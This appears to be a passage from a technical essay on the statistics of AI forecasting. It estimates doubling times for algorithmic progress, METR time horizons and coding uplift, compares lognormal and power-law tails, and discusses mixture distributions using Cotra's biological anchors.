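The forecasts cover different periods, and the tournament's question about algorithms concerned only image classification. Even so, a historical estimate for image classification was about 0.75 years, and both sides expected slower progress than that. Using the superforecasters' medians in Cotra's model moves the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because of their forecasts for compute prices and spending. Some of their forecasts soon looked too cautious. Hadshar notes that by 2023 a training run had already cost more than they had predicted for 2024.

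### Algorithmic progress in language models

Epoch AI's best-known estimate for language models is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much data and modelling can go into a single doubling time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of larger models and datasets, they started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and the amount of training data.

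They then let each parameter and each piece of data become more effective over time at a constant exponential rate. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute:

```
1 / T_compute = 1 / T_parameters + 1 / T_data
```

where each T is a doubling time. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions of the model by leaving out observations and predicting them. They used at most three models from any publication, so that a few publications with many similar models wouldn't make the result look too certain. These are some of their estimates:

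| Analysis | Doubling time, months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 |
| Allowing for the size of the vocabulary | 8.0 | 4.0 to 17.1 |
| Ten best models pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 |
| Systems without the transformer architecture | 8.8 | −30.6 to 34.8 |

The central estimates are close together, but the intervals differ more. Pooling the ten best models allows for uncertainty about the form of the equation and lowers the bottom of the interval from 4.5 months to 1.5. Even the preferred model's interval implies a wide range of outcomes. Over nine years, a doubling time of 14.3 months gives a gain of about 190-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 17 million-fold.

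The negative number in the last row is an example of the ordering problem. Read literally, the interval includes a doubling time of zero, or instant doubling, and excludes every growth rate between −0.39 and 0.34 doublings a year, including zero, which would mean no progress. Ho and colleagues nevertheless correctly describe the result as statistically insignificant. An interval for the growth rate would have avoided the confusion.

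The parameter and data effects also show why a modeller should keep the joint distribution of fitted coefficients. Neither yearly effect was significant on its own, but their errors tended to cancel because the data were not enough to tell which of the two had improved. Drawing the two effects independently would make total progress look far more uncertain than the fit implies. It is better to draw a whole bootstrapped set of coefficients, or just the total.

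Ho and colleagues also tried a more direct method, measuring how much less compute later models needed to match an older one. The doubling time was 5.9 months for models matching GPT-2, 6.9 for Gopher and 14.9 for Megatron-LM, so the estimate varied by a factor of 2.5 depending on the reference model.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022), an earlier analysis of image classification, found a mean doubling time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. Its formula divides the effect of compute by the yearly effect of better algorithms, so we would expect a long upper end when the data are consistent with a small yearly effect.

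Both intervals are closer to symmetric on a logarithmic scale than on the scale of months or growth rates, so a lognormal is a reasonable summary of either. Fitting a lognormal to the 95% interval of the preferred language model estimate gives a median of 8 months and an 80% interval of 5.5 to 11.7 months. This distribution covers only progress in the initial training stage up to 2023, not later techniques that improve a trained model. Ho and colleagues also caution that future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or faster if investment grows.

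### METR's time horizons

To estimate the doubling time of time horizons, METR first fits a curve of success against task length for each AI system and finds the length at which the system succeeds half the time. It then fits a line to the logarithm of these horizons against release date. In January, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Tasks | Doubling time, days | Reported interval | Growth per year |
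|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | old | 196 | 162 to 223 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | old | 165 | 129 to 211 | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | new | 131 | 107 to 161 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | old | 109 | none | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | new | 89 | none | 17-fold |

On the new tasks, starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2023 shortens the estimated doubling time from 131 days to 89, well outside the reported interval. Changing the tasks alone shortens it from 165 days to 131. METR found that the new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the fitted trend steeper.

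METR's most recent measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time was then about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is again about tenfold growth a year. Earlier in the year, *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. The headline figure showed no sign of this slowdown by November.

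METR's intervals come from a three-layer bootstrap over families of similar tasks, tasks within each family, and attempts at each task. They measure how much the estimate would vary with a fresh set of tasks. They do not cover the choice of start date or several other sources of uncertainty that METR (2026) lists in a March note on modelling assumptions. Reasonable alternatives to the success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human task times may have inflated the leading models' horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

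Even large errors of this kind affect the growth rate only if they change over time. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. Even if the overestimate grew steadily from nothing for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 35% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, correcting it would lengthen the doubling time only from 131 days to about 143. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reaches a similar result by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The harder tasks may have had stronger human testers, which would affect the slope, but the available data could not test this.

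The scale is a more awkward problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes on the new tasks, so a trend that begins with it in 2023 includes this easy stretch, and some of the trend's speed may come from measuring difficulty in human time. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more generally that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals. This is acceptable if the milestone is defined on the same measure as the trend, but a modeller should be wary of applying a horizon's growth rate to another quantity.

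### How much to widen

A modeller who wants METR's trend as an input for the next two years could use the fit since 2023 on the new tasks. If its reported interval is 95%, the matching lognormal has a median of 131 days and an 80% interval of 115 to 150. This distribution leaves out uncertainty about which window to use. A simple alternative uses the fastest and slowest estimates in the table, 89 and 196 days, as the 10th and 90th percentiles. The median is almost unchanged at 132 days, but the distribution is three times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

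| Distribution | 80% interval for the doubling time | 80% interval for the two-year gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reported error only | 115 to 150 days | 29 to 82 |
| Widened to cover the windows | 89 to 196 days | 13 to 295 |

The second row is still a judgement, but past revisions suggest that it isn't too wide. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, and Hadshar cites later work with more data that put it at about 6 months. For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu nearly halved an earlier estimate of 16 months. These revisions changed the estimates by factors of 1.7 and 1.8. The widened distribution gives about a 5% chance that the true trend is at least 1.7 times slower than the median, and the same chance that it is at least 1.7 times faster. Two well-known revisions are a biased sample, but I strongly doubt that the narrow version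 is anyone's considered belief.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a case where the choice of window determined the forecast. In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. On the latest estimates of the three main trends, 400 days of growth from 5 hours gives about 20 hours using the full record, 40 using models since 2023, and 110 using models since 2024. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In November, according to Faisal, leading models could do tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to Cotra's 80th percentile, although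 METR had changed the tasks again by then.

Recent data deserve extra weight when there is a reason to think that growth has changed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, but a few models per year are weak evidence of a new trend. The case for a new trend is stronger if there is a possible cause, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests one. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of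 this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A modeller who accepts the finding can multiply the older growth rate by a lognormal factor with a median of 2, since 1.3 and 3 are almost equally far from 2 on a logarithmic scale. The factor should apply only to a growth rate estimated from data before the change, because applying it to a trend that includes 2026 would count the acceleration twice.

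### The doubling time of coding uplift

Sometimes there is barely enough data to fit a trend. The AI Futures Project's 2026 update needs the doubling time of coding uplift minus one, and its main evidence is a pair of surveys of Anthropic's employees. The employees' estimates of uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 2 months.

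Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was ahead of the company's long-term trend in general capabilities, so the forecasters replaced its release date with the date on which the trend would have reached the same level. This raised the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo then chose a median of 5 months, partly in deference to two other researchers, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift grows more slowly. In the simple three-parameter model, this last adjustment lengthens the time to full automation from 15 months to 21.

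A critic can repeat the timing correction because its method is stated. Trusting other people's judgement to move from 3.5 to 5 months is harder to examine, but not unreasonable when the data are this poor. A line through two points fits perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate a standard error. The corrected doubling time is also sensitive to the earlier survey. It falls to 2.9 months if the true uplift then was 1.15 instead of 1.25, and rises to 4 months if it was 1.35.

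Employees may well overestimate their uplift, but that alone doesn't justify a longer doubling time. If they reported twice the true gain in both surveys, the growth rate would be unaffected. If they overstated uplift by 10% both times, the true doubling time would be shorter, at 2.9 months, because subtracting one to get the gain magnifies the error in the earlier figure. The true trend would be slower only if the exaggeration grew between the surveys. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, and that one of them looked at the simple model's results before setting his parameters.

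A modeller might turn the median into a distribution by using a lognormal with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 10 months. This lognormal puts about a quarter of the probability below the corrected survey figure of 3.5 months and 4.5% below the raw figure of 2 months. The 80% interval for the wait is then 11 to 42 months. A forecaster who trusts the surveys more than the researchers' impressions should lower the median to put more of the probability below 3.5 months.

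## Telling lognormal tails from power-law tails with little data

The tail of an input distribution matters most when a forecast depends on rare, extreme values, such as the worst AI incident in a century or the best of ten thousand research ideas. In these cases, the usual alternative to a lognormal is a power law, which has a heavier tail. The two can match across the range of the data but differ several-fold just beyond it.

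### Power laws and their exponents

A quantity x follows a power law above a cut-off m if its density there is proportional to a fixed negative power of x:

```
density               f(x) ∝ x^(−α)              for x above m
chance of exceeding   P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)      where a = α − 1
quantile              Q(p) = m · (1 − p)^(−1/a)
```

Statisticians also call this a Pareto distribution. Some papers report α as the exponent and others report a, so it helps to check which one a number refers to. All exponents below are values of a. If a is 1, a tenfold larger value is ten times as rare, and if a is 2, a hundred times as rare. The mean is infinite when a is 1 or less, and the variance when a is 2 or less.

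On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −α. For a lognormal with parameters μ and σ, the log density is

```
ln f(x) = constant − ln x − (ln x − μ)² / (2σ²)
slope   = −1 − (ln x − μ) / σ²
```

On a log-log plot, a lognormal's slope steepens by 2.3/σ² with each order of magnitude. If σ is 1, the curve bends sharply. If σ is 3.4, as in an example from Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette's *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009), the slope changes by only 0.6 over three orders of magnitude. (They give 0.3 because they measure the exponent along a line from x = 1 instead of at x itself.) Lifland's distribution for the required time horizon, with a σ of 3.74, would look even straighter.

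### A matched pair

A lognormal with a median of 1 and a σ of 2 has a 90th percentile of 13 and a 99th percentile of 105. A Pareto tail through the same two points has an exponent of ln 10 / ln(105/13), or 1.10.

| Percentile | Lognormal | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 90th | 13 | 13 |
| 95th | 27 | 24 |
| 99th | 105 | 105 |
| 99.9th | 480 | 850 |
| 99.99th | 1,700 | 6,900 |
| 99.999th | 5,100 | 55,000 |

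Each additional nine in the percentile multiplies the Pareto value by 8.1, while the lognormal's multiplier falls from 4.6 to 3.5 to 3.0. In a sample of 100, about ten observations exceed 13 and one exceeds 105, so the sample ends roughly where the two distributions start to diverge. The lognormal's mean is 7.4, but it rises to 15.8 if the Pareto tail replaces everything above 13.

The difference also grows with the number of draws. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives that the typical best of K Pareto draws grows in proportion to K^(1/a). In the matched pair, the median best of 100 draws is about 140 for the lognormal and 150 for the Pareto, while the median best of 10,000 draws is about 2,000 for the lognormal and 9,600 for the Pareto. A model in which AI systems try far more research ideas than people do could therefore depend heavily on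 which distribution is chosen.

### The standard test

Researchers used to draw the plot, see a line that looked straight and announce a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, replaced this with a statistical procedure:

1. Choose the cut-off. For each candidate, fit a power law to the data above it and find the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative probabilities (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance). Keep the cut-off with the smallest gap.

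2. Estimate the exponent by maximum likelihood. With n observations above the cut-off m, the estimate is a = n / Σ ln(xᵢ/m), and its standard error is about a/√n.

3. Test the fit. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and count how many have a larger gap than the real data. Reject the power law if 10% or fewer do.

4. Fit a lognormal to the same observations and compare the likelihoods. The log of their ratio shows which distribution fits better, and a further calculation shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

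Uncertainty in the estimated exponent limits how far anyone can extrapolate a power-law tail. With 50 observations above 13 and an estimated exponent of 1.10, the standard error is 0.16. Moving the exponent up or down by one standard error changes the 99.99th percentile from 6,900 to 3,100 or 19,000. That range is wider than the gap between the lognormal and power-law estimates.

The third step is easy to pass with little data. Clauset and colleagues found that samples of 100 values from a lognormal with a σ of 2, and even from an exponential distribution, typically passed as power laws.

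The fourth step favors the lognormal, because the part of a lognormal above the cut-off turns into a power law as σ grows without limit and μ falls to match. A properly fitted lognormal therefore can't have a lower likelihood than the power law, as *Bitcoin UTXO Values Are Heavy-Tailed but not Power-Law Distributed* (2026) points out. An earlier version of that analysis didn't let the fit reach this limit, and correcting it changed the reported comparisons. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* (2018) notes that a test can reject lognormals that differ from the power-law limit, but not the whole lognormal family.

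### Twenty-four data sets and 928 networks

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had suggested were power laws, from word counts to wars. In 17 of them, the power law passed the fit test. The likelihood comparison distinguished the power law from the lognormal at the 10% level in only six of the 24, and five of those favoured the lognormal. The sixth, the sizes of web downloads, favoured the power law, but the power law had failed the fit test there. The power law is also a limiting case of the lognormal, so a lognormal fit allowed to reach that limit would have fitted at least as well.

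Among the 17 data sets that passed, the comparison was conclusive only for telephone calls, where it favoured the lognormal. That tail contained about 100,000 customers. For the other 16, a modeller could have defended either a lognormal or a power law.

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, then ran similar tests on node degrees (the number of connections each node has) in 928 network data sets. Many network scientists believed that degrees generally follow power laws. The lognormal fitted better in 48% of the data sets and the power law in 12%, and the tests were inconclusive in the other 40%. Only 4% met the strictest definition of a power-law network.

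In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) responded to the preprint by arguing that nobody should expect real data to follow a pure power law. Their definition requires only that the tail eventually approach one, and 49% of the undirected networks they examined met their criteria. They also argue that no finite sample can test this looser hypothesis, because the distribution may have any shape below an arbitrarily high threshold. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) attributes many apparent departures from power laws to the networks' limited size.

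The looser criteria, which count a network as power-law if the estimated exponent is below 4, are easy to meet. *Distinguishing subsampled power laws from other heavy-tailed distributions* (2024) applied the same threshold to a lognormal with a σ of 2 and a median of 7.4. The lognormal still counted as a power law until the cut-off passed 17 million, a level that about one draw in eight trillion would exceed.

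Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, describes two camps of researchers, one studying finite networks and the other studying their limits at infinite size. The first camp's approach is the useful one for a forecasting model, because knowing that a tail eventually becomes a power law doesn't constrain the 99.99th percentile.

Even the fitted exponent can be sensitive to how the cut-off is handled. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, reanalysed 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection. In about 10% of them, the estimated variance switched between finite and infinite depending on how many of the nodes tied at the cut-off were included in the fit. For one network of physics co-authors, the exponent was 3.0 or 6.0 depending on which range of cut-offs the program searched.

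### How many observations are enough?

Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 observations to estimate a power law's exponent, and about 1,000 above the cut-off to locate the cut-off. *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) gives a rule of thumb that a power law should hold over two to three orders of magnitude on both axes. Covering two orders of magnitude in frequency requires at least 100 observations in the tail, and covering three requires at least 1,000.

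Telling a lognormal tail from a power-law tail usually takes more data. Malevergne and colleagues used the most powerful unbiased test available. It calculates ln(x/m) for every observation x above the cut-off m, then divides the standard deviation of these values by their mean. The ratio should be close to 1 for a power law and lower for a lognormal.

For the lognormal in the matched pair, the true ratio is 0.87 above the 90th percentile and 0.92 above the 99th. An approximate calculation shows how many observations would give an 80% chance of rejecting a power law at the 5% level:

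| Cut-off | True ratio | Needed above the cut-off | Needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | 0.87 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 99th percentile | 0.92 | 800 | 80,000 |

A higher cut-off hurts twice, because the remaining curve is straighter and fewer observations lie above it.

Malevergne and colleagues applied their test to US cities in the 2000 census, for which the comparison by Clauset and colleagues had been inconclusive. The test did not reject a power law with an exponent of about 1.4 for the largest 1,000 or so cities, but it did once they included smaller ones. This is strong evidence against the lognormal fitted to all cities, which has a σ of only 1.25. Malevergne and colleagues consider the matter settled, but a much wider lognormal could still produce a similar top 1,000.

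*The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) shows that the top 14% to 16% of travel distances looked like a power law in a sample of a few thousand trips, but that this apparent tail had vanished by 10,000 trips. The likelihood comparison favoured the lognormal even at 1,000 trips. Pooling trips from different people also made the tail look more like a power law. The test rejected a power law for 53% of individual travellers, but for only 17% of pooled samples of the same size. Pooling incidents from unrelated causes should likewise make their tail look more like a power law.

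### What a mechanism can add

When there is too little data to tell the two tails apart, knowing how large values arise can sometimes settle the question. Malevergne and colleagues explain that a small change to the random proportional growth behind many lognormals produces a power law instead. If sizes shrink in a typical period but something keeps topping them up from below, by however little, the distribution settles into one with a Pareto tail. Its exponent a solves E[gᵃ] = 1, where g is the random growth factor. If ln g is normal with mean −0.05 and standard deviation 0.3, then a = 2 × 0.05 / 0.3², or about 1.1, as in the matched pair.

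Suppose the damage from a spreading incident grows exponentially until someone stops it. If the chance of stopping it is the same in every hour, damage follows a power law whose exponent is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. If the time to stop it is instead roughly normally distributed, damage is roughly lognormal. A modeller with no records of large losses could still check which assumption better fits the response times from small incidents.

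Mechanisms are weaker evidence than they may seem, because a modeller can easily invent one for either tail. They help most when they imply something else the modeller can check, as with the response times.

### Algorithmic improvements, researchers and incidents

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured how much individual improvements to language models reduce training compute. Most reduced it by a factor of less than 1.5, and a handful approached or exceeded 2. Switching from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer reduced it by a factor of 352 at 2023 compute levels. Together with a better balance between model size and training data, this switch accounted for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

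This is far too little data for a tail test, and sample size is not the only problem. If the ordinary improvements followed a power law starting at 1 with a median of 1.3, the chance of an improvement as large as 352 would be about one in 5 million. So even a power law fitted to the small improvements would practically rule out the most important one. Rare changes of architecture look more like a separate category than the tail of the ordinary improvements.

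The sizes of the gains aren't fixed, either. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from the Transformer at a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, and they extrapolated the figure for 2023 from much smaller experiments. The gains also don't multiply. The improvements they tested gave a combined gain of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A simulation that draws independent improvements from a heavy-tailed distribution and multiplies them would probably exaggerate progress.

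There is plenty of data on differences between researchers, though it measures output only crudely. Clauset and colleagues had publication counts for about 400,000 mathematicians. They fitted a power law with an exponent of 3.3 to the 988 people with at least 133 papers, and a lognormal fit almost exactly as well. The two curves were also nearly tied for citations to about 415,000 scientific papers. A modeller can use such data to find the productivity of a one-in-a-thousand researcher, but not to determine which curve to follow beyond the best people observed.

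The far tail matters most for damage from incidents, which is also the input with the fewest large cases. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, started with only 24 cyber catastrophes from 30 years and added over 150 smaller events from insurance claims, using the number of victims as a stand-in for losses. They found a power law plausible. Events ten times as large were 5 to 7 times as rare, which gives an exponent between 0.70 and 0.85. They estimate that an event 100 times larger than the largest of 2020 to 2024, costing $100 billion to $250 billion, happens about once in 206 years.

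That estimate depends on the choice of distribution family. A lognormal that matches their power law at the top 10% and top 1% of events would make such an event rarer than once in 2,000 years. With around 150 events, passing a fit test is weak evidence for the power law's shorter interval. An exponent below 1 also implies an infinite average loss, so the power law must stop holding above some loss size.

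### When the data cannot decide

A physical limit can make the choice of tail matter much less. In the matched pair, suppose that values above 1,000 are impossible, so the program sets any larger draw to 1,000. The mean is then 7.1 with the lognormal tail and 7.6 with the Pareto, compared with 7.4 and 15.8 without the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an AI example. If the low-level programs that run on AI chips already reach 50% efficiency, improving them can at most double their speed, whatever curve fits past gains. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and have no such obvious ceiling. Losses from an incident cannot exceed the value of everything exposed to it.

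The upper limit has to reflect a real constraint, because with a heavy tail it can determine the answer. For a power law with an exponent of 0.81, raising the upper limit from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times the cut-off multiplies the average loss by almost five.

Without a convincing limit, the modeller should run the model with each tail and report both results. If the results agree on the question at hand, the modeller can use either tail. If they differ, the forecast needs a weight for each tail, and even a small weight on the heavier one can greatly raise the probability of extreme values. In the matched pair, a value above 10,000 is about 32 times as likely under the Pareto as under the lognormal, so giving the Pareto a 10% weight makes such a value about four times as likely as under the lognormal alone.

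## Combining several hypotheses in a mixture distribution

Giving one tail a 10% weight and the other 90% creates a mixture distribution. A mixture is a weighted sum of several distributions, one for each hypothesis, with weights that add up to one:

```
density                  f(x) = w1·f1(x) + w2·f2(x) + ...
cumulative probability   F(x) = w1·F1(x) + w2·F2(x) + ...
```

To draw a value, a program picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and then draws from that hypothesis's distribution. Averaging draws from every hypothesis would be a mistake, because the average may be a value that is unlikely under all of them. The program should also record which hypothesis it picked, since other inputs may depend on it.

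### What a single curve hides

Suppose a forecaster has two equally plausible theories about a compute requirement. One gives a lognormal centred on 10^28 FLOP and the other a lognormal centred on 10^36 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude. The mean exponent of the mixture is 32. Its variance is the variance within each theory plus the squared distance of each theory's centre from the mean, or 1 + 4² = 17, so the standard deviation is about 4.1 orders of magnitude.

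A modeller might replace the mixture with one lognormal that has the same mean and variance on the logarithmic scale. Another shortcut is to average the two theories' quantiles, so that the new 10th percentile, for example, is halfway between their 10th percentiles. Averaging the quantiles' exponents gives a lognormal centred on 10^32 with a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude.

| Method | Below 10^30 | 10^30 to 10^34 | Above 10^40 |
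|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 49% | 2% | almost 0 |
| Single lognormal | 31% | 37% | 2.6% |
| Averaged quantiles | 2% | 95% | almost 0 |

The largest run in the toy model has reached 10^27 FLOP. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the middle column is the chance that the milestone arrives between three and seven years from now. This is unlikely under both theories, but averaging their quantiles makes it nearly certain.

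Averaging quantiles makes more sense when forecasters share a theory but disagree about a number. If two forecasters fit the same trend and get medians of 10^31 and 10^32 FLOP, averaging their quantiles gives a curve centred between theirs and no wider, which is a reasonable compromise. But the result depends on the scale. In the two-theory example, averaging FLOP instead of exponents moves the median from 10^32 to 5 × 10^35. A mixture is the same on every scale because it averages probabilities. Grace and colleagues also used a mixture, with equal weight on each respondent, to make the combined curve from their survey of AI researchers.

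### Six biological anchors

The best-known mixture in AI forecasting comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). The mixture is now mainly of historical interest, but the report is unusually explicit about how each part was built. It estimates how much compute transformative AI (TAI) would require with 2020 algorithms under six hypotheses, each "anchored" to something in biology.

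Four of the hypotheses multiply three quantities:

```
training FLOP = F × H × D

F = FLOP per subjective second
H = effective horizon length, in subjective seconds
D = number of horizons' worth of training data
```

A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra centred F, the computation a model performs per subjective second, on 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain. The effective horizon length is roughly how long a model must run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. The amount of data D grows in proportion to the model's number of parameters raised to a power of about 0.8.

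Cotra was less sure of the horizon than of anything else. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to learn new skills might need feedback over months or years. A real task probably mixes several timescales, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mix. In one calculation in the report, a fraction q of the data can have the shortest horizon, one second, a fraction q of the remainder can have a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra therefore split the range into three bands, each spanning three orders of magnitude, and gave the horizon a log-uniform distribution within each.

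| Hypothesis | Source of the distribution | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by a brain in 32 years, times a skewed lognormal | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, horizon of 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
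| Long horizon | Horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, times a skewed lognormal | 10^41 | 10% |

The other 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is higher than any of these hypotheses predict. The two skewed lognormals have standard deviations of about 5 orders of magnitude. The one for the lifetime hypothesis has a median of 1,000 and leans towards higher values, because human engineers are usually less efficient than nature. The one for evolution has a median of 1 and leans towards lower values, because engineers could probably avoid some of evolution's waste.

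An Epoch AI summary gives 15% to the short horizon and 20% to the long one, the reverse of Cotra's text. Cotra's text also misprints the lower end of the long band as 8.8 hours, which doesn't fit the stated median of one year. The medians are heavily rounded. The three horizon hypotheses differ only in H, so adjacent medians should be almost exactly 3 orders of magnitude apart, but they are 3.5 apart in Cotra's text and 2.5 apart in the summary. The short and long medians are therefore probably near 10^31.5 and 10^37.5.

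### How six humps add up to a plateau

Cotra simulated these distributions, so they have no simple formula, but each can be approximated roughly by a lognormal with the stated median. The next table shows the average probability per order of magnitude for the sum of these lognormals, weighted by Cotra's weights. It gives results for two standard deviations for each hypothesis: 4 orders of magnitude, which is closer to the spread in the report, and 1.5.

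| Range of the requirement | Wide hypotheses | Narrow hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 to 10^30 | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| 10^30 to 10^33 | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 10^33 to 10^36 | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| 10^36 to 10^39 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 10^39 to 10^42 | 3.5% | 3.4% |

With the wide hypotheses, the mixture is nearly flat from 10^30 to 10^39 FLOP, at around 6% per order of magnitude. This agrees with Cotra's published forecast, in which each extra order of magnitude of compute added a little over 6 percentage points. With the narrow hypotheses, the probability peaks between 10^33 and 10^36 FLOP, where each order of magnitude is about a third more likely than in the range below and nearly twice as likely as in the range above. So the flatness depends as much on Cotra's uncertainty within each hypothesis as on the number of hypotheses.

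Small changes in the weights have little effect on a flat mixture. Swapping the short and long weights, as the Epoch AI summary does, lowers the chance that the requirement is below 10^33 FLOP from 35% to 32% in the wide version.

### Are the anchors relevant at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that AI will reach the brain's abilities by a different method, which nobody yet knows, so the computation the brain used is a poor guide to how much AI will need. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that figure to forecast when AI will arrive. If Yudkowsky is right, no choice of weights helps, because all six of the estimates being combined are irrelevant.

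One reply is that the anchors can still set an upper bound on the answer. Epoch AI's summary notes that training a single enormous model is an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so the date it implies can serve as a soft upper bound. Cotra makes a similar case for the evolution anchor. A training run of 10^41 FLOP would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020, and even experts have little basis for confidence that it would fail. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, a 2019 system that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation than all animals' nervous systems perform in one second. If AI had to repeat evolution's work, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons.

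I find this persuasive for the top of the distribution but much less so for the middle. AlphaStar's success suggests that evolution is a poor guide to what AI needs, which is partly Yudkowsky's point. The medians of 10^31 to 10^38 depend on the further assumption that the model must be about as large as a brain and learn about as inefficiently as the neural networks of 2020.

The objection has little effect on the forecast unless it includes an estimate of the requirement. Suppose a reader gives 30% to the hypothesis that the anchors are irrelevant. If the reader then spreads that 30% evenly from 10^24 to 10^44 FLOP, the chance of a requirement below 10^33 rises from 35% to only 38%, because the mixture was already close to flat. If the reader instead thinks a better method will almost certainly need less than 10^33, the chance rises to 55%.

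Cotra's views moved towards smaller requirements. In 2022 she brought her median date for transformative AI forward from 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to find short horizons more plausible. By 2026 she was working at METR and basing her forecasts of software abilities on measured time horizons, which don't require a comparison with the brain, but these forecasts were also too cautious.

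### Three anchors for automated coding

The AI Futures Model also needs a compute requirement, in this case for an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The 2025 version set the requirement by asking what time horizon such a system would have. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from August, combines three methods in a mixture:

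- Time horizon. The modeller extrapolates METR's measurements to the horizon that an automated coder would need.
- Coding uplift. The modeller enters today's uplift and its current doubling time. These fix how quickly AI takes over coding tasks as it improves, and the model then calculates the capability at which it can do all of them.
- Revenue. The modeller fits an exponential curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, then guesses what the revenue will be when the company gets an automated coder.

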